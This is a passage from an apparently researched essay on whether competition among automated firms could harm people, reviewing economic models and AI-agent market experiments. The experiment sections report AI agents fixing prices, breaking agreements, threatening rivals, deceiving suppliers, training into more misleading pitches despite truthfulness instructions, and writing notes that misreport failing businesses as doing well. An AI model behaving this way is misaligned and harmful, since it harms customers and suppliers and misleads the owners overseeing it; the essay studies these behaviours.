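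Unequal returns reduce an owner's share far more than unequal saving does. An owner who saves 99% like everyone else, but earns 5% a year while they earn 6%, sees her share fall by 78% over the same 10,000-fold growth. This matters for Critch's argument because paying dividends lowers the amount a company reinvests, which hurts it slowly, while waiting for human approval might lower its return on everything it owns. Christiano's calculation therefore counters the worry that companies will lose out by paying dividends, but it doesn't address whether they will lose out by waiting for human approval.

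The formula also fails when there is war or expropriation. A rival who seizes half of her property reduces her share in one day by as much as 28-million-fold growth would. Christiano thought this competition was more likely to do harm through war and insecure property rights. He also pointed out that taxes usually move much more than four percentage points of income from high savers to low savers. Places with low taxes might win in the end, but he expected that to take even longer.

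This calculation bears on drift, one of the seven links, because it tests whether competition alone would make companies stop caring about people. It assumes that owners can keep and spend what they own, an ability they lose later in the stories.

### When automation can pay for itself

Investment in robots and data centres has to come from savings, including those of workers. If automation cuts workers' wages, they save less, and automation may run short of funds before it has replaced them. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) work out when this stops being a problem, a point they call "breakaway".

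Their economy has physical capital *K*, human labour *L* and artificial labour Λ. Artificial labour does the work of people, but its owners can buy it, copy it and accumulate it as they would machinery. It performs a fraction *β* of all tasks. The two kinds of labour combine into a quantity *M*, which combines with capital to give output *Y*:

*M* = [(1 − *β*)*a*^*θ* *L*^*ρ* + *β*Λ^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*Y* = *K*^*α* *M*^(1 − *α*)

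The term *a*^*θ* measures how much AI helps people with the tasks they still do. A higher *ρ* makes it easier to substitute artificial labour for human labour, and *α* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. The owners of each input save a fixed fraction of what they earn. The "breakaway surplus" is then:

*B* = saving from capital and artificial-labour income − investment needed to maintain and extend automation

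Breakaway happens when *B* is at least zero, because automation can then continue without workers' savings.

For example, suppose capital earns 40% of output, *ρ* is 0.5, and the stock of artificial labour equals 64% of the stock of effective human labour. Artificial labour does half of all tasks and output is 100. Workers then earn 33.3, and the owners of capital and artificial labour earn 66.7 and save half, or 33.3. If automation needs 34 of investment, the owners fall short and depend on workers' savings. Now suppose artificial labour's share of tasks rises to 60%. Output falls to 97.3, because there isn't yet enough artificial labour to do the extra tasks as well as people did them. But workers' income falls to 26.5, and the owners' income rises to 70.8. The owners save 35.4, which covers the required investment even if it has risen to 35, so automation has reached breakaway.

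In Edhan and Hellman's model, automation can become self-financing while it shrinks the economy, because it moves income to people who invest it in more automation. Edhan and Hellman take the required pace of automation as given, so the model doesn't explain why anyone would automate at a loss of output. The competitive pressure Critch describes might be a reason, but that would need a separate model.

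Breakaway can also be temporary. It lasts only if further automation never pushes the surplus back below zero. In the simplest version of the model, automating another 1% of tasks costs five times as much when artificial labour already does 90% of them as when it does 50%. The model allows the required pace of automation to slow as the last tasks are automated, so the total cost need not grow without limit.

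A larger stock of artificial labour raises total wages if it is a poor enough substitute for people. When capital earns 40% of output, this requires an elasticity of substitution below 2.5, where a higher number means easier replacement. The elasticity in the example is 2, so adding more artificial labour would raise wages slightly, although giving it more of the tasks lowered them.

Automation eliminates jobs more slowly than it takes over tasks, because most jobs combine several tasks. If artificial labour can do a random 90% of tasks, a job made of one task has a 10% chance of still needing a person, but a job made of ten tasks has a 65% chance. As automation approaches 100%, total wages can fall towards zero while the few people who still have jobs earn more than ever.

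Edhan and Hellman also ask how long investors would choose to keep using workers' savings. If outside money costs more to use than their own, investors who expect wages to fall may start using less of it while it is still worth having.

The model tests only one requirement of a closed loop, that it can fund itself without workers. An economy can meet this requirement without being a closed loop. Companies today already pay for much of their investment out of profits, which they earn by selling things to people, including workers. In the example above, the owners spend the other half of their income. The model leaves open who owns the machines, so these owners could be ordinary citizens with shares. It also assumes that everything produced finds a buyer. Edhan and Hellman say that judging people's welfare would require further assumptions.

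### Production for whoever can pay

In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) starts with an economy where no person works or manages, which is the end of Edhan and Hellman's path. He asks whether profit-seeking automated firms would still make what people want. He answers with a theorem he credits to Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet economist who developed linear programming to plan production.

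The model lists goods and processes that turn some goods into others, starting from a supply of natural resources such as land. The purpose of the economy is to maximise what people consume, with each good weighted by its market price. Some goods, such as engines, never reach consumers, so they have no market price. The theorem gives them "shadow prices", which are their values in making other things.

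Suppose a car sells for $20,000, and making it takes one engine and $12,000 worth of other goods that people would buy. The engine's shadow price is $8,000, the price at which the car factory breaks even. Someone who finds a way to make the engine from $6,000 worth of goods can earn a $2,000 profit, and switching also leaves $2,000 worth of goods for people to consume. The theorem generalizes this link between profit and consumption. No small change to the production plan can improve it exactly when, at some set of shadow prices, every running process breaks even and no idle process could make a profit. Profit-seeking firms would therefore stop at the same plans as a central planner who wanted to serve consumers.

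Accounting gives a reason to doubt that automated firms could sustain themselves by trading only with one another. In the combined accounts of such a closed loop, the firms' payments to one another cancel out. If they sell nothing to people but use land or ore that people would pay for, the total is negative, so at least one firm must be losing money. The loop could break even only by using resources that nobody would pay for. The companies in the Production Web story, however, use up farmland and drinking water.

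But the model describes a single moment, so it has no investment. Real investors can cover a firm's losses for years if they expect sales later, and investors in a growing loop could always expect more robots next year. McAllester says that a real economy would have to adjust towards the best plan step by step, and that its designers would need to make sure each step was still directed at what people consume. He says that this process could have weaknesses but doesn't analyse them.

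The result is also much less comforting for people with no money. If a rich man will pay $5 for water for his lawn and a penniless family needs the same water to drink, the best plan in this model is to water the lawn. McAllester acknowledges that the rich get more "votes" than the poor. He suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income, then sets the question of fairness aside.

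In his economy, though, people's survival depends on how fairly income is distributed. Nobody earns wages, and firms make no profit under the best plan. His equations imply that everything people consume is worth the same as the natural resources, so all the income goes to the owners of those resources. Everyone else depends on the owners' generosity or on the government. The economy could pass McAllester's test for alignment even while most of the population suffered the harm in the last of the seven links.

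Prices must also reflect what people want, which is less certain if AI does the shopping. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain that prices would stay roughly right despite shopping assistants' mistakes if each buyer was small and the mistakes were independent and averaged zero. If a million assistants each buy one item too many or too few at random, the total error is typically about a thousand items, but if they all err in the same direction, it is a million.

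### Machines as customers

McAllester assumes that all consumers are human, but the economist Anton Korinek does not. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) treats people and machines as two kinds of "entity" that supply labour and absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. A server farm absorbs electricity and replacement parts much as a family absorbs food and clothing, and it doesn't need to be conscious to do so. Korinek concludes that an economy run by machines for machines is possible. *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) argues that the claim that people are necessary to provide demand is a fallacy.

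Korinek studies which combinations of human and machine populations an economy can sustain. If machines are not very productive, every extra machine leaves less for people. If they are more productive, having some machines lets the economy support more people than it could without them. Past a certain point, people and machines compete again because both need resources in fixed supply, such as land. The danger, in his view, is that machines could outbid people for land while most other goods got cheaper. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a summary of his work by the Darden business school, describes ordinary people falling below subsistence. He proposes a guaranteed subsistence income, property that only humans may hold, and steering technology in a safer direction.

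In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas works through a case that ends very differently. The owners of an automated economy want only 200 units of fish and coconuts, while their machines could produce 10,000. Nobody else has money, so most of the machines sit idle and the economy shrinks. The outcomes differ because Korinek assumes there is always demand for more output, while Imas assumes the owners' demand is limited. An owner who reinvests 99% of her income for its own sake would keep the factories as busy as demand from machines would.

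A machine counts as a customer here only if it keeps some of what it earns and spends it on itself. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which this happens through a process like natural selection. AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than the rest, and buyers can't perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, AI produces only more AI, and human consumption falls to zero.

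This model is the closest thing to a formal version of the Production Web's ending, and it covers closure, drift and loss of oversight together. But it assumes that some machines are misaligned from the start, as Kosoy thought Critch's were. A stable outcome may also take a very long time to arrive. Suppose one steel-mining robot in a thousand is a mutant that uses all its steel to make copies of itself. If the other robots give people 5% of their steel, the mutants need about 630 years to become half the fleet. If the others give people 60%, the mutants need only about 50 years, which leaves people much less time to learn to spot them.

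Governments could tax the machines. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect wage taxes to fail first, and consumption taxes to fail later if AI systems absorb resources that never reach a human consumer. They then treat the machines' capital as something to harvest, like a forest. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. In the steel loop, this tax would take 1.6 tonnes a year per robot. The fleet would still grow by 11%, and people would receive 16% of the steel. The calculation assumes that the government can still collect the tax, so it can't be used to study failure to stop.

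### Owners and the agents they can't watch

Economists already study what happens when an employer (the "principal") hires someone (the "agent") whose work she can't fully observe. Suppose a project earns $100,000 if it succeeds. The chance of success is 90% if the manager works hard and 50% if he doesn't, and hard work costs him the equivalent of $10,000. The owner can see only whether the project succeeds. To get him to work hard, she has to offer a $25,000 bonus for success, because a 40-percentage-point better chance of getting the bonus must be worth $10,000 to him. She then pays $22,500 on average, which is $12,500 more than his effort costs him. This excess is his "agency rent". She keeps $67,500 on average, compared with $50,000 if she offered no bonus.

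In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Robin Hanson uses this body of work to dispute two scenarios from an earlier essay by Christiano about losing control of AI. In one, machines pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as profit, until the targets no longer match what people want. In the other, influence-seeking systems spread through society, and an automated company might take the money and run. Hanson reads both as agency problems so severe that people end up worse off than if they had never hired the agent. He knows of nothing in the literature that supports this. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so as clever as an agent can be, and still find that these agents earn modest rents.

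Hanson expects rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. In one example, doubling both the value of the project and the cost of effort doubles the rent, but it also doubles the owner's gain. Hanson also imagines a twelve-year-old king choosing advisers, and says it is far from obvious that the child does worse with cleverer ones. He thinks that anyone who believes AI is a special case has to show why.

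Stuart Armstrong replied in *and the ai would have got away with it too if* that advisers sometimes depose child kings, a kind of failure that economists rarely include in their models. Another commenter objected that advisers depose adult rulers too. A historian could check whether they do so just as often. If they do, the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser may not be the cause.

A more basic problem is that the owner in these models can always refuse to offer a bonus. If the project had a 70% chance of success without hard work, she would have to offer a $50,000 bonus to get hard work and would keep only $45,000 on average. She would do better to offer no bonus and keep $70,000 on average. Her freedom to refuse limits the agent's rent. The models also usually assume that courts enforce contracts and that the owner knows everything the agent might do. Modest losses are unsurprising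 under these conditions, but the conditions break down late in the failure stories.

Christiano replied that he didn't expect unusually large rents. He thought ordinary rents would make AI systems richer, and the danger would come later, from what they did with the wealth. He compared this to the rise of China, which he said makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Agency models can help estimate how fast AI systems might accumulate wealth, but they don't cover the conflict that could follow. They are most useful for studying delegation and loss of oversight.

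More recent work by Catalini (2026) supports Hanson's opponents on oversight by describing a growing gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify. Suppose a lawyer used to charge $1,000 to write a contract and a second lawyer charged $200 to check it. If software now writes the contract for $1, the check accounts for nearly the whole cost, and a company that wants thousands of contracts will be tempted to skip it. This can happen because agents get cheaper, even if they don't become more capable. Catalini expects profits to move to whoever can verify work or insure it, so the gap may also create businesses that help to close it.

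*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the same analysis to AI agents that give work to other AI agents. It uses "agency loss" to mean the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does. This offers a way to quantify Alexander's worry about a hundred layers of companies. If each layer lost 2% of the value the customer wanted and nobody made up the loss, only about 13% would be left after the hundredth. Customers would normally leave such a chain for a shorter one if they could tell how much they were losing.

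## Experiments with AI agents that trade and compete

Economic models start from assumptions about how automated firms would behave. Researchers can also observe AI systems running small simulated firms. Most of these experiments study prices, because economists can calculate what sellers would charge if they competed and if they formed a cartel, then see which the AI systems' prices are closer to.

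In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had pairs of simple learning programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. The programs learned by trial and error from their own profits and could not send each other messages, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting too, and then both returned to the high price, much as members of a cartel do. Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews this work and the dispute that followed. Some economists suspect that such programs can get stuck at high prices because they stop experimenting too early, not because they have learned to coordinate.

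*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment in which two GPT-4 agents set prices in the same market for 300 rounds. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention coordination. Each agent could see the recent rounds and short notes it had written to itself. Prices soon rose above the competitive level, by an amount that varied with small changes in the wording of the instructions. The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices up partly to avoid a price war.

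These agents followed their instructions, and the high price depended on both of them charging it, because a seller who charged it alone would lose customers to the other. So obedient systems can harm people through their interaction, as Critch argued. But the people harmed here are customers, while the owners earn more than they would under competition. The harm also comes from too little competition, whereas in Critch's Production Web it comes from too much.

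### Bans and enforcement

Agents that can exchange messages fix prices more openly. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes auctions with three AI buyers and three AI sellers. Every model tested used the message channel to agree on minimum prices and enforce them, although each auction lasted only eight rounds.

*Institutional AI* (2026) tests two ways of preventing collusion in a market that Lin and colleagues devised in 2024, where two firms decide how much of each of two goods to produce. AI firms in that market tend to divide it between them without exchanging messages, each withdrawing from the good that the other makes more cheaply. The 2026 study ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions: no rule, an instruction in the prompt not to collude, and outside enforcement. Lee reports that enforcement reduced collusion but the instruction did not.

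That is encouraging for Critch's proposal to change the conditions of competition instead of every firm's software. It is less clear that the agents disobeyed the instruction. A firm that stops making a product because its rival makes it more cheaply might be colluding or just making a sensible business decision.

### Rival vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, has published vivid examples of misconduct by AI agents. Its *Vending-Bench 2* puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine for a year and scores the model by its final bank balance. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

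Inc. Russia describes a round from July 2026 between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it cut its price to $2.14 too. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus.

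Each model has an incentive to undercut the others. Suppose the three machines sell 30 bottles a day between them and customers always choose the cheapest. At $2.15, each model sells ten bottles and makes $6.50 in profit. A model that charges a cent less can sell all 30 and make $19.20 a day until the others respond. Alexander's fish farmers had the same kind of incentive to switch off their filters, but customers benefit when these models break their agreement.

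Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six runs of that round. It broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. Opus 5 also started selling stock wholesale to its rivals. It offered discounts to those that charged retail prices that suited it and threatened a price war against those that refused. This is a small example of automated firms becoming one another's suppliers, though everything they traded was still meant for people.

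Whether the models obeyed their owner depends on what the owner wants. Andon Labs has instructed models to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, and forming a cartel arguably follows that instruction. A real owner who could be prosecuted for price-fixing might not want them to form one.

One model's conduct can determine whether a cartel forms. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reported five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 started every cartel. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

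In September, none of the models colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers four Arena games between those three, which ended with average balances of $8,094, $10,530 and $7,930. The earlier models had formed cartels in all six of their runs. If both groups had been equally likely to collude, a split this complete would occur by chance about once in 210 tries. The change in models is therefore probably the cause, unless Andon Labs also changed the game.

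All three September models deceived their suppliers, however. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Competition may encourage this behavior, though none of it requires a rival. Testing that would require comparing how often each model deceives suppliers when it runs alone and when it competes in the Arena.

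The rules may also affect whether agents collude. The simulated management in the July round accepted complaints but never acted on them. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 noticed a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, reasoned that the rules did not seem to forbid price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. In another case it turned down a cartel because the plan was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs concluded that Opus 4.8 declined such offers out of concern for consequences, whereas an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons. If so, fining cartels might prevent many of them. Andon Labs could test this by adding fines to half the runs.

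The models often detected that they were in a simulation, and sometimes used this as an excuse in their written reasoning. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it under the name of market stabilisation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't think the artificial setting is a reason to dismiss the results, because nobody has shown that current models reliably distinguish a game from real life.

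### Training a model to win customers

The vending models already had their tendencies before they were tested. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how competition might produce such tendencies. They had a language model write two sales pitches for the same product, showed both to 20 simulated customers, and trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. They did this for 1,024 products, then tested the model on another 1,024. They repeated the experiment with election candidates' appeals for votes and social media posts meant to attract attention, using two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

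The trained models usually won more customers, and their messages were usually more misleading, despite explicit instructions to stay truthful. Another model, GPT-4o, checked each pitch against the product description. The share of Qwen's pitches it found to contain misrepresentation rose 57% after training, from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about 9 pitches to about 15 in a test set of 1,024 products. On social media, a training method that also used the simulated readers' comments raised Qwen's rate of disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79%.

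El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods. One method raised Llama's sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while the other raised sales by 5.9% and deceptive marketing by 14%. The sales gains are percentage points above an even split in contests with the untrained model.

Some results also go against the idea of a trade-off between honesty and success. The training that gave Qwen 57% more misrepresentation improved its sales by only 0.08 points. Llama became more popular on social media while its disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. El and Zou also tried describing the simulated audience by age, income and education instead of by biography. Misleading sales pitches and populist speeches still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement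 of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

This is good evidence of drift, because the models moved away from an explicit instruction while getting better at what the training rewarded. It is weaker evidence for a multipolar failure, because one model wrote both pitches and no rival reacted to anything it did. A monopoly that trained its sales software this way could get the same result. Since the models had instructions to be truthful, Kosoy could reasonably call this ordinary misalignment.

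A race to the bottom also requires honest firms to lose business. To test this, researchers could remove every misleading pitch from the training data and measure how many sales the resulting model lost. This would quantify what a company gives up by being good to people, which Christiano asked Critch about. If honesty reduced sales by half a percentage point, competition would be a poor explanation for dishonesty. El and Zou suggest checking for misleading behaviour during training, but warn that no single check would catch everything.

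### Sharing a resource

In a third kind of experiment, the agents are themselves worse off if they fail to cooperate, as on Alexander's lake. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a resource that regrows each month. Each agent has to balance what it can take now against preserving the resource. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the usual set-up as five copies of one model in one of three scenarios.

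Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to a maximum of 100. Five boats can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If they take 15 each, only 25 tonnes remain, which grow back to 50. The next month, there aren't enough fish for the boats to catch 75 tonnes again.

Only the largest and most capable models of 2024 ever kept the resource going, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of cases. Newer models are much stronger, so that figure is a poor guide to how they would perform. The more lasting finding is that communication between the agents was key to success. In the vending machine and auction experiments, communication helped the agents form cartels. Talking lets agents reach agreements in both settings, but the people who buy the drinks have no part in the conversation, unlike everyone who needs the fish.

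These experiments support part of Critch's view that automated firms could agree on production but not on protecting people. The agents can sometimes agree to protect something, at least if they depend on it. The companies in the Production Web don't depend on drinking water or oxygen, so they lack that reason to preserve them.

To test the simpler explanation that the agents failed because they didn't foresee the results of their actions, GovSim's designers added a sentence to the prompt saying how much everyone can take before the resource starts to shrink. If that is enough to save the fish, the agents were short-sighted rather than greedy, and a better forecast would help more than a new rule. Other researchers have added elected leaders, sanctions and reputations to this kind of simulation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines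 whether agents can govern themselves once the resource is failing.

### Swapping the actors

None of this yet tests Critch's most distinctive claim, that it hardly matters who carries out each step. The best test would be to swap the actors between roles. For example, four AI models could be assigned to run a simulated mine, steelworks, bank and inspectorate in 24 different ways. Researchers could run each assignment 20 times under fierce competition and 20 times under mild competition, 960 runs in total, and measure how much of the output reaches people.

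If about 20% reaches people under fierce competition and 60% under mild competition, regardless of which model plays which role, Critch is right about this economy. If the share falls to 20% only when one particular model runs the bank, the sensible response is to replace that model. Researchers could also remove a firm halfway through a run and see whether another takes over its function.

Lee has run part of this test. In the simulated market, four firms sell similar products that each cost 1.00 to make. Each firm should charge about 1.33 under competition and about 2.05 in a perfect cartel. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash). Some markets had four copies of one model, some had two copies each of two models, and one had all four models. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times for 200 rounds,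 randomising which model ran which firm. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit and could not communicate.

Lee measures collusion by profit:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if firms earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a cartel. It can be negative if prices are very low or so high that customers stop buying.

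| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
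| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Outcomes in these markets depended heavily on which models were competing. Gemini always opened at 3.00, higher than the other models' average, and prices tended to settle at whatever level they had reached after about 30 rounds. The index was therefore much higher when DeepSeek was paired with Gemini (0.73) than with Claude (0.33). When Gemini was absent, no other model kept prices high in its place. Prices settled in only 11 of 100 runs with a GPT firm, compared with 102 of 120 without one.

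By contrast, *Institutional AI* found roughly as much collusion between models from different providers as between two copies of the same model, according to Lee. Lee's averages are consistent with this, since mixed markets overall were not significantly less collusive than unmixed ones. But particular combinations could still differ greatly, and most of Lee's estimates of their mixing effects are too uncertain to rely on individually. The evidence for differences between the unmixed markets is much stronger.

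Two of Lee's results look more like a multipolar failure than ordinary collusion does. The four GPT firms mostly stayed close to one another's prices, and prices drifted upwards until customers were worse off than under a cartel and the firms earned less than they would by competing. Nobody gained, much as when the two programs bid up the price of a book on fly genetics. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at the opening 3.00, where each firm earned less than half the competitive profit. By Lee's formula for demand, a firm that cut its price to 2.05 would have earned about 13 times as much until the others followed. Yet the agents' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, so an owner who read only those notes would have thought the business was doing well.

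Both failures look like incompetence, though, so more capable models might avoid them. Better models might also behave more alike, if a market has one best way to make money. Lee expects this ranking of models to go out of date quickly, and larger models may behave differently.

Lee's experiment also leaves out the mechanism that is supposed to make Critch's process robust. A GPT firm that loses money stays in the market for all 200 rounds. In the Production Web, it would lose its customers and close, or its owners would buy better software. If owners copied whichever rival earned the most, many different starting mixtures might become all-DeepSeek markets, because DeepSeek firms earned more than their partners in every two-model market, usually by charging a few cents less. Critch expects competition to produce the same outcome from different starting points, but here customers would pay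 less, since the index in all-DeepSeek markets is only 0.24. The all-DeepSeek outcome is not certain, because Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek in the market with one of each model, although Lee describes the ranking as the same.

All of Lee's firms also do the same job, so the experiment cannot show whether a model that is harmless as a steelmaker is dangerous as a banker. If an outcome persisted through every swap, the cause might be a flaw the models share, since developers train them in similar ways on similar text. A convincing test would therefore include different kinds of actors, such as human managers, simple fixed rules, and models trained to put customers first.

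### Owners, buyers and time

In Hanson's agency models, an owner can refuse a bad deal. The simulated firms have no owner who can read the accounts mid-year, take back the money or stop using the model, so these experiments cannot show whether competition would lead owners to give up their reviews. Researchers could add owners without much difficulty and let each one pause trading for a day to review the firm. They could then see whether firms with regular reviews fall behind and whether their owners respond by cancelling the reviews.

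The buyers are artificial too. Lee models them with an equation, and El and Zou use GPT-4o-mini to play 20 characters. El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, close to the result in simulation. This shows that the sales gains carry over to people, but it doesn't show whether people would notice or punish a false claim after buying the product. El and Zou point out that simulated buyers will become more realistic if people start leaving their shopping to AI assistants. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, by contrast, AI systems start businesses and compete for real profits.

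Slow changes are harder to reproduce. The self-copying robots in the earlier steel example took decades or centuries to make up half the fleet, and an experiment that lasts 200 rounds or one simulated year could miss such a process entirely. Researchers can easily run more rounds, but they would also need to simulate an economy in which firms can grow, invest and build other firms.

A closed loop can form only if firms sell to one another, and in the pricing and vending experiments they sell only to customers outside the group. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, has AI agents for consumers that search for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay, and AI agents for the businesses that respond to them. Microsoft built it to measure how well such markets serve people and how vulnerable they are to manipulation and bias. The consumer agents still act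 for people, but researchers can add other kinds of market.

A useful experiment would test Grey and Segerie's story of a steel company whose purchasing software drifts towards suppliers that answer within seconds. Researchers could offer a purchasing agent the same ore at the same price from two suppliers, one that replies immediately and one that takes a day because a person must approve the sale. They could then lower the slower supplier's price until the agent switched. Suppliers that kept people involved could probably survive if a 1% discount were enough, but they would have good reason to automate if it took 30%.

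## What automated markets and firms have done so far

At the end of July 2026, 22% of US businesses were using AI, up four percentage points from the start of the year, according to a Census Bureau survey cited in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026). Firms in the survey expected the share to rise another three points within six months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI over the previous winter, and that firms then expected the share to reach 22% in six months, which it had by July.

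Large firms are much more likely to use AI. In the Census release of 22 October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, averaged over six surveys, compared with 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49 employees. The software developer Simon Willison charted these numbers in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Comparisons with 2025 are unreliable because the Census Bureau changed its question that November. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the old question covered AI used in "producing goods or services", while the new one covers AI used in "any of its business functions", which includes a bookkeeper's use of a chatbot.

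Other counts are much higher. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September. Part of the gap arises because the Census figure gives a nail salon the same weight as a supermarket chain. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the winter figure from 18% to 32%.

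### Does holding back cost anything yet?

A rising share isn't enough to establish adoption, the first of the seven links, because none of these surveys shows whether the firms that held back lost business. Evidence about profits comes closer. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations in May and June 2026. Of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisations were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. But only 37% of all respondents credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before.

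AI mostly doesn't raise profits, which could mean that firms are under little pressure to buy it, but a race would produce the same numbers. Suppose two rival firms each save $1 million with AI and both pass the savings on to customers as lower prices. Neither will report a gain, but a third firm that has to match those prices without AI will lose money. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare firms like the third with their rivals, which McKinsey's survey doesn't do.

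The effects on jobs have also been small. Tran reports that only 2% of employers in a February Census survey had cut jobs because of AI. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on employment or productivity at their own firms over three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Executives may be worse at forecasting layoffs than at forecasting purchases. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, about twice as many respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce as said a year later that it had done so.

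### Who still reads the code

A firm can use AI every day without letting it make decisions. In the February Census survey, about half of the firms using AI didn't appear to use it for any specified task, and most of the others said it supplemented their employees. MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a poll of small-business workers in which only 6% of those who used AI said they automated work with minimal human involvement.

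Software companies have gone furthest, and one of them gave researchers its records. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare each one's output before and after, and account for other changes at the company by looking at colleagues whose habits had stayed the same in those months.

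The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also commented less often in the reviews they still did. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

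People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests than before, but more than twice as many in total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 at the end. On these figures, the number that a person reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

This is the best evidence so far for delegation, the second link. Much as in Critch's story about check-ins, managers let reviews lapse when reviewing became the slowest part of the job. But the pressure came from an executive's target, and one company's records can't show whether it would have lost out to rivals by keeping the old rules. The company was also, according to He and colleagues, an unusually favourable place to try AI, with no limits on what developers could spend.

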